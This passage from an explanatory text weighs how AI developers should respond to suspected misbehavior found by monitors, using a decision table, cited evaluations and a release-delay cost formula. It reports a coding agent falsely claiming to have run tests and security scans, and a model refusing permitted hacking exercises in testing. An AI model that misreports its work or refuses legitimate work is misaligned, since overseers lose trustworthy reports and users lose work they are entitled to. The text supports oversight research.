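| Decision | Evidence to have first | Cost if the candidate is an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Read more cases | A cluster that looks coherent | A few hours |
| Add a monitor | A frozen definition and the grader's precision on current runs | Reviewers' time and ignored alerts |
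| Repair an environment | A few runs that clearly show the fault | Some engineering work |
| Retrain the model | Replication, a harmful outcome and a tested cause | Side effects of needless training |
| Delay a release | A serious possible harm and a rough probability | Lost revenue and useful features |

Some repairs need almost no statistics. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reviewed 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers. Reading the transcripts was enough to show that its score was weak evidence of whether it could solve those tasks. Similarly, the monitoring team could have installed the missing test program in September, before it knew whether the candidate type was real.

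A monitor needs more evidence because someone has to read its alerts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors and found that those that missed less misbehavior generally raised more false alarms. Half of the test cases contained misbehavior, so a monitor that does well there could still produce mostly false alarms in real use, where misbehavior may be much rarer.

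Retraining on the grader's verdicts would be a mistake at this stage. The grader's precision is 8%, so more than nine out of ten penalties would go to reports that were not false, and the agent might learn to avoid mentioning tests at all. Installing the test program is a better option, since it removed most of the false reports on the tasks in the experiment.

The false security scans are harder to decide about. Suppose the team has seen three apparent cases shortly before a release and thinks there is a 20% chance that the behavior is real. Waiting for ten confirmed cases could take months. Let $q$ be the probability that the behavior is real, $H$ the harm that a delay would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the delay. Delaying costs $C$ either way, and releasing costs $qH$ on average, so a delay is worthwhile if

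$$q > \frac{C}{H}$$

If a delay costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm from a real problem, delaying is worthwhile when the probability that the problem is real is above 5%. At 20%, delaying is better than releasing the agent unchanged, even though the candidate is probably an artifact. Delaying for an artifact would waste $1 million, while releasing the agent with a real problem would cost $19 million more than delaying.

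As a third option, the company could have its deployment software reject any code that lacks a log from the security scanner itself. This might take an engineer two days, and it would block unscanned code whether or not the agent's false reports form a real behavior type. A delay makes sense only if the company can't add this safeguard in time or doesn't trust it.

This calculation is weak because $q$ and $H$ are guesses, and a large enough $H$ can justify any delay. The team should therefore write down both numbers before deciding, along with the evidence that would end the delay. For instance, it could agree to release the agent if engineers read the next 1,000 flagged turns within a week and find no real case. At the suspected rate, those turns should contain about three real cases, so finding none would be fairly strong evidence that the behavior is rarer than suspected.
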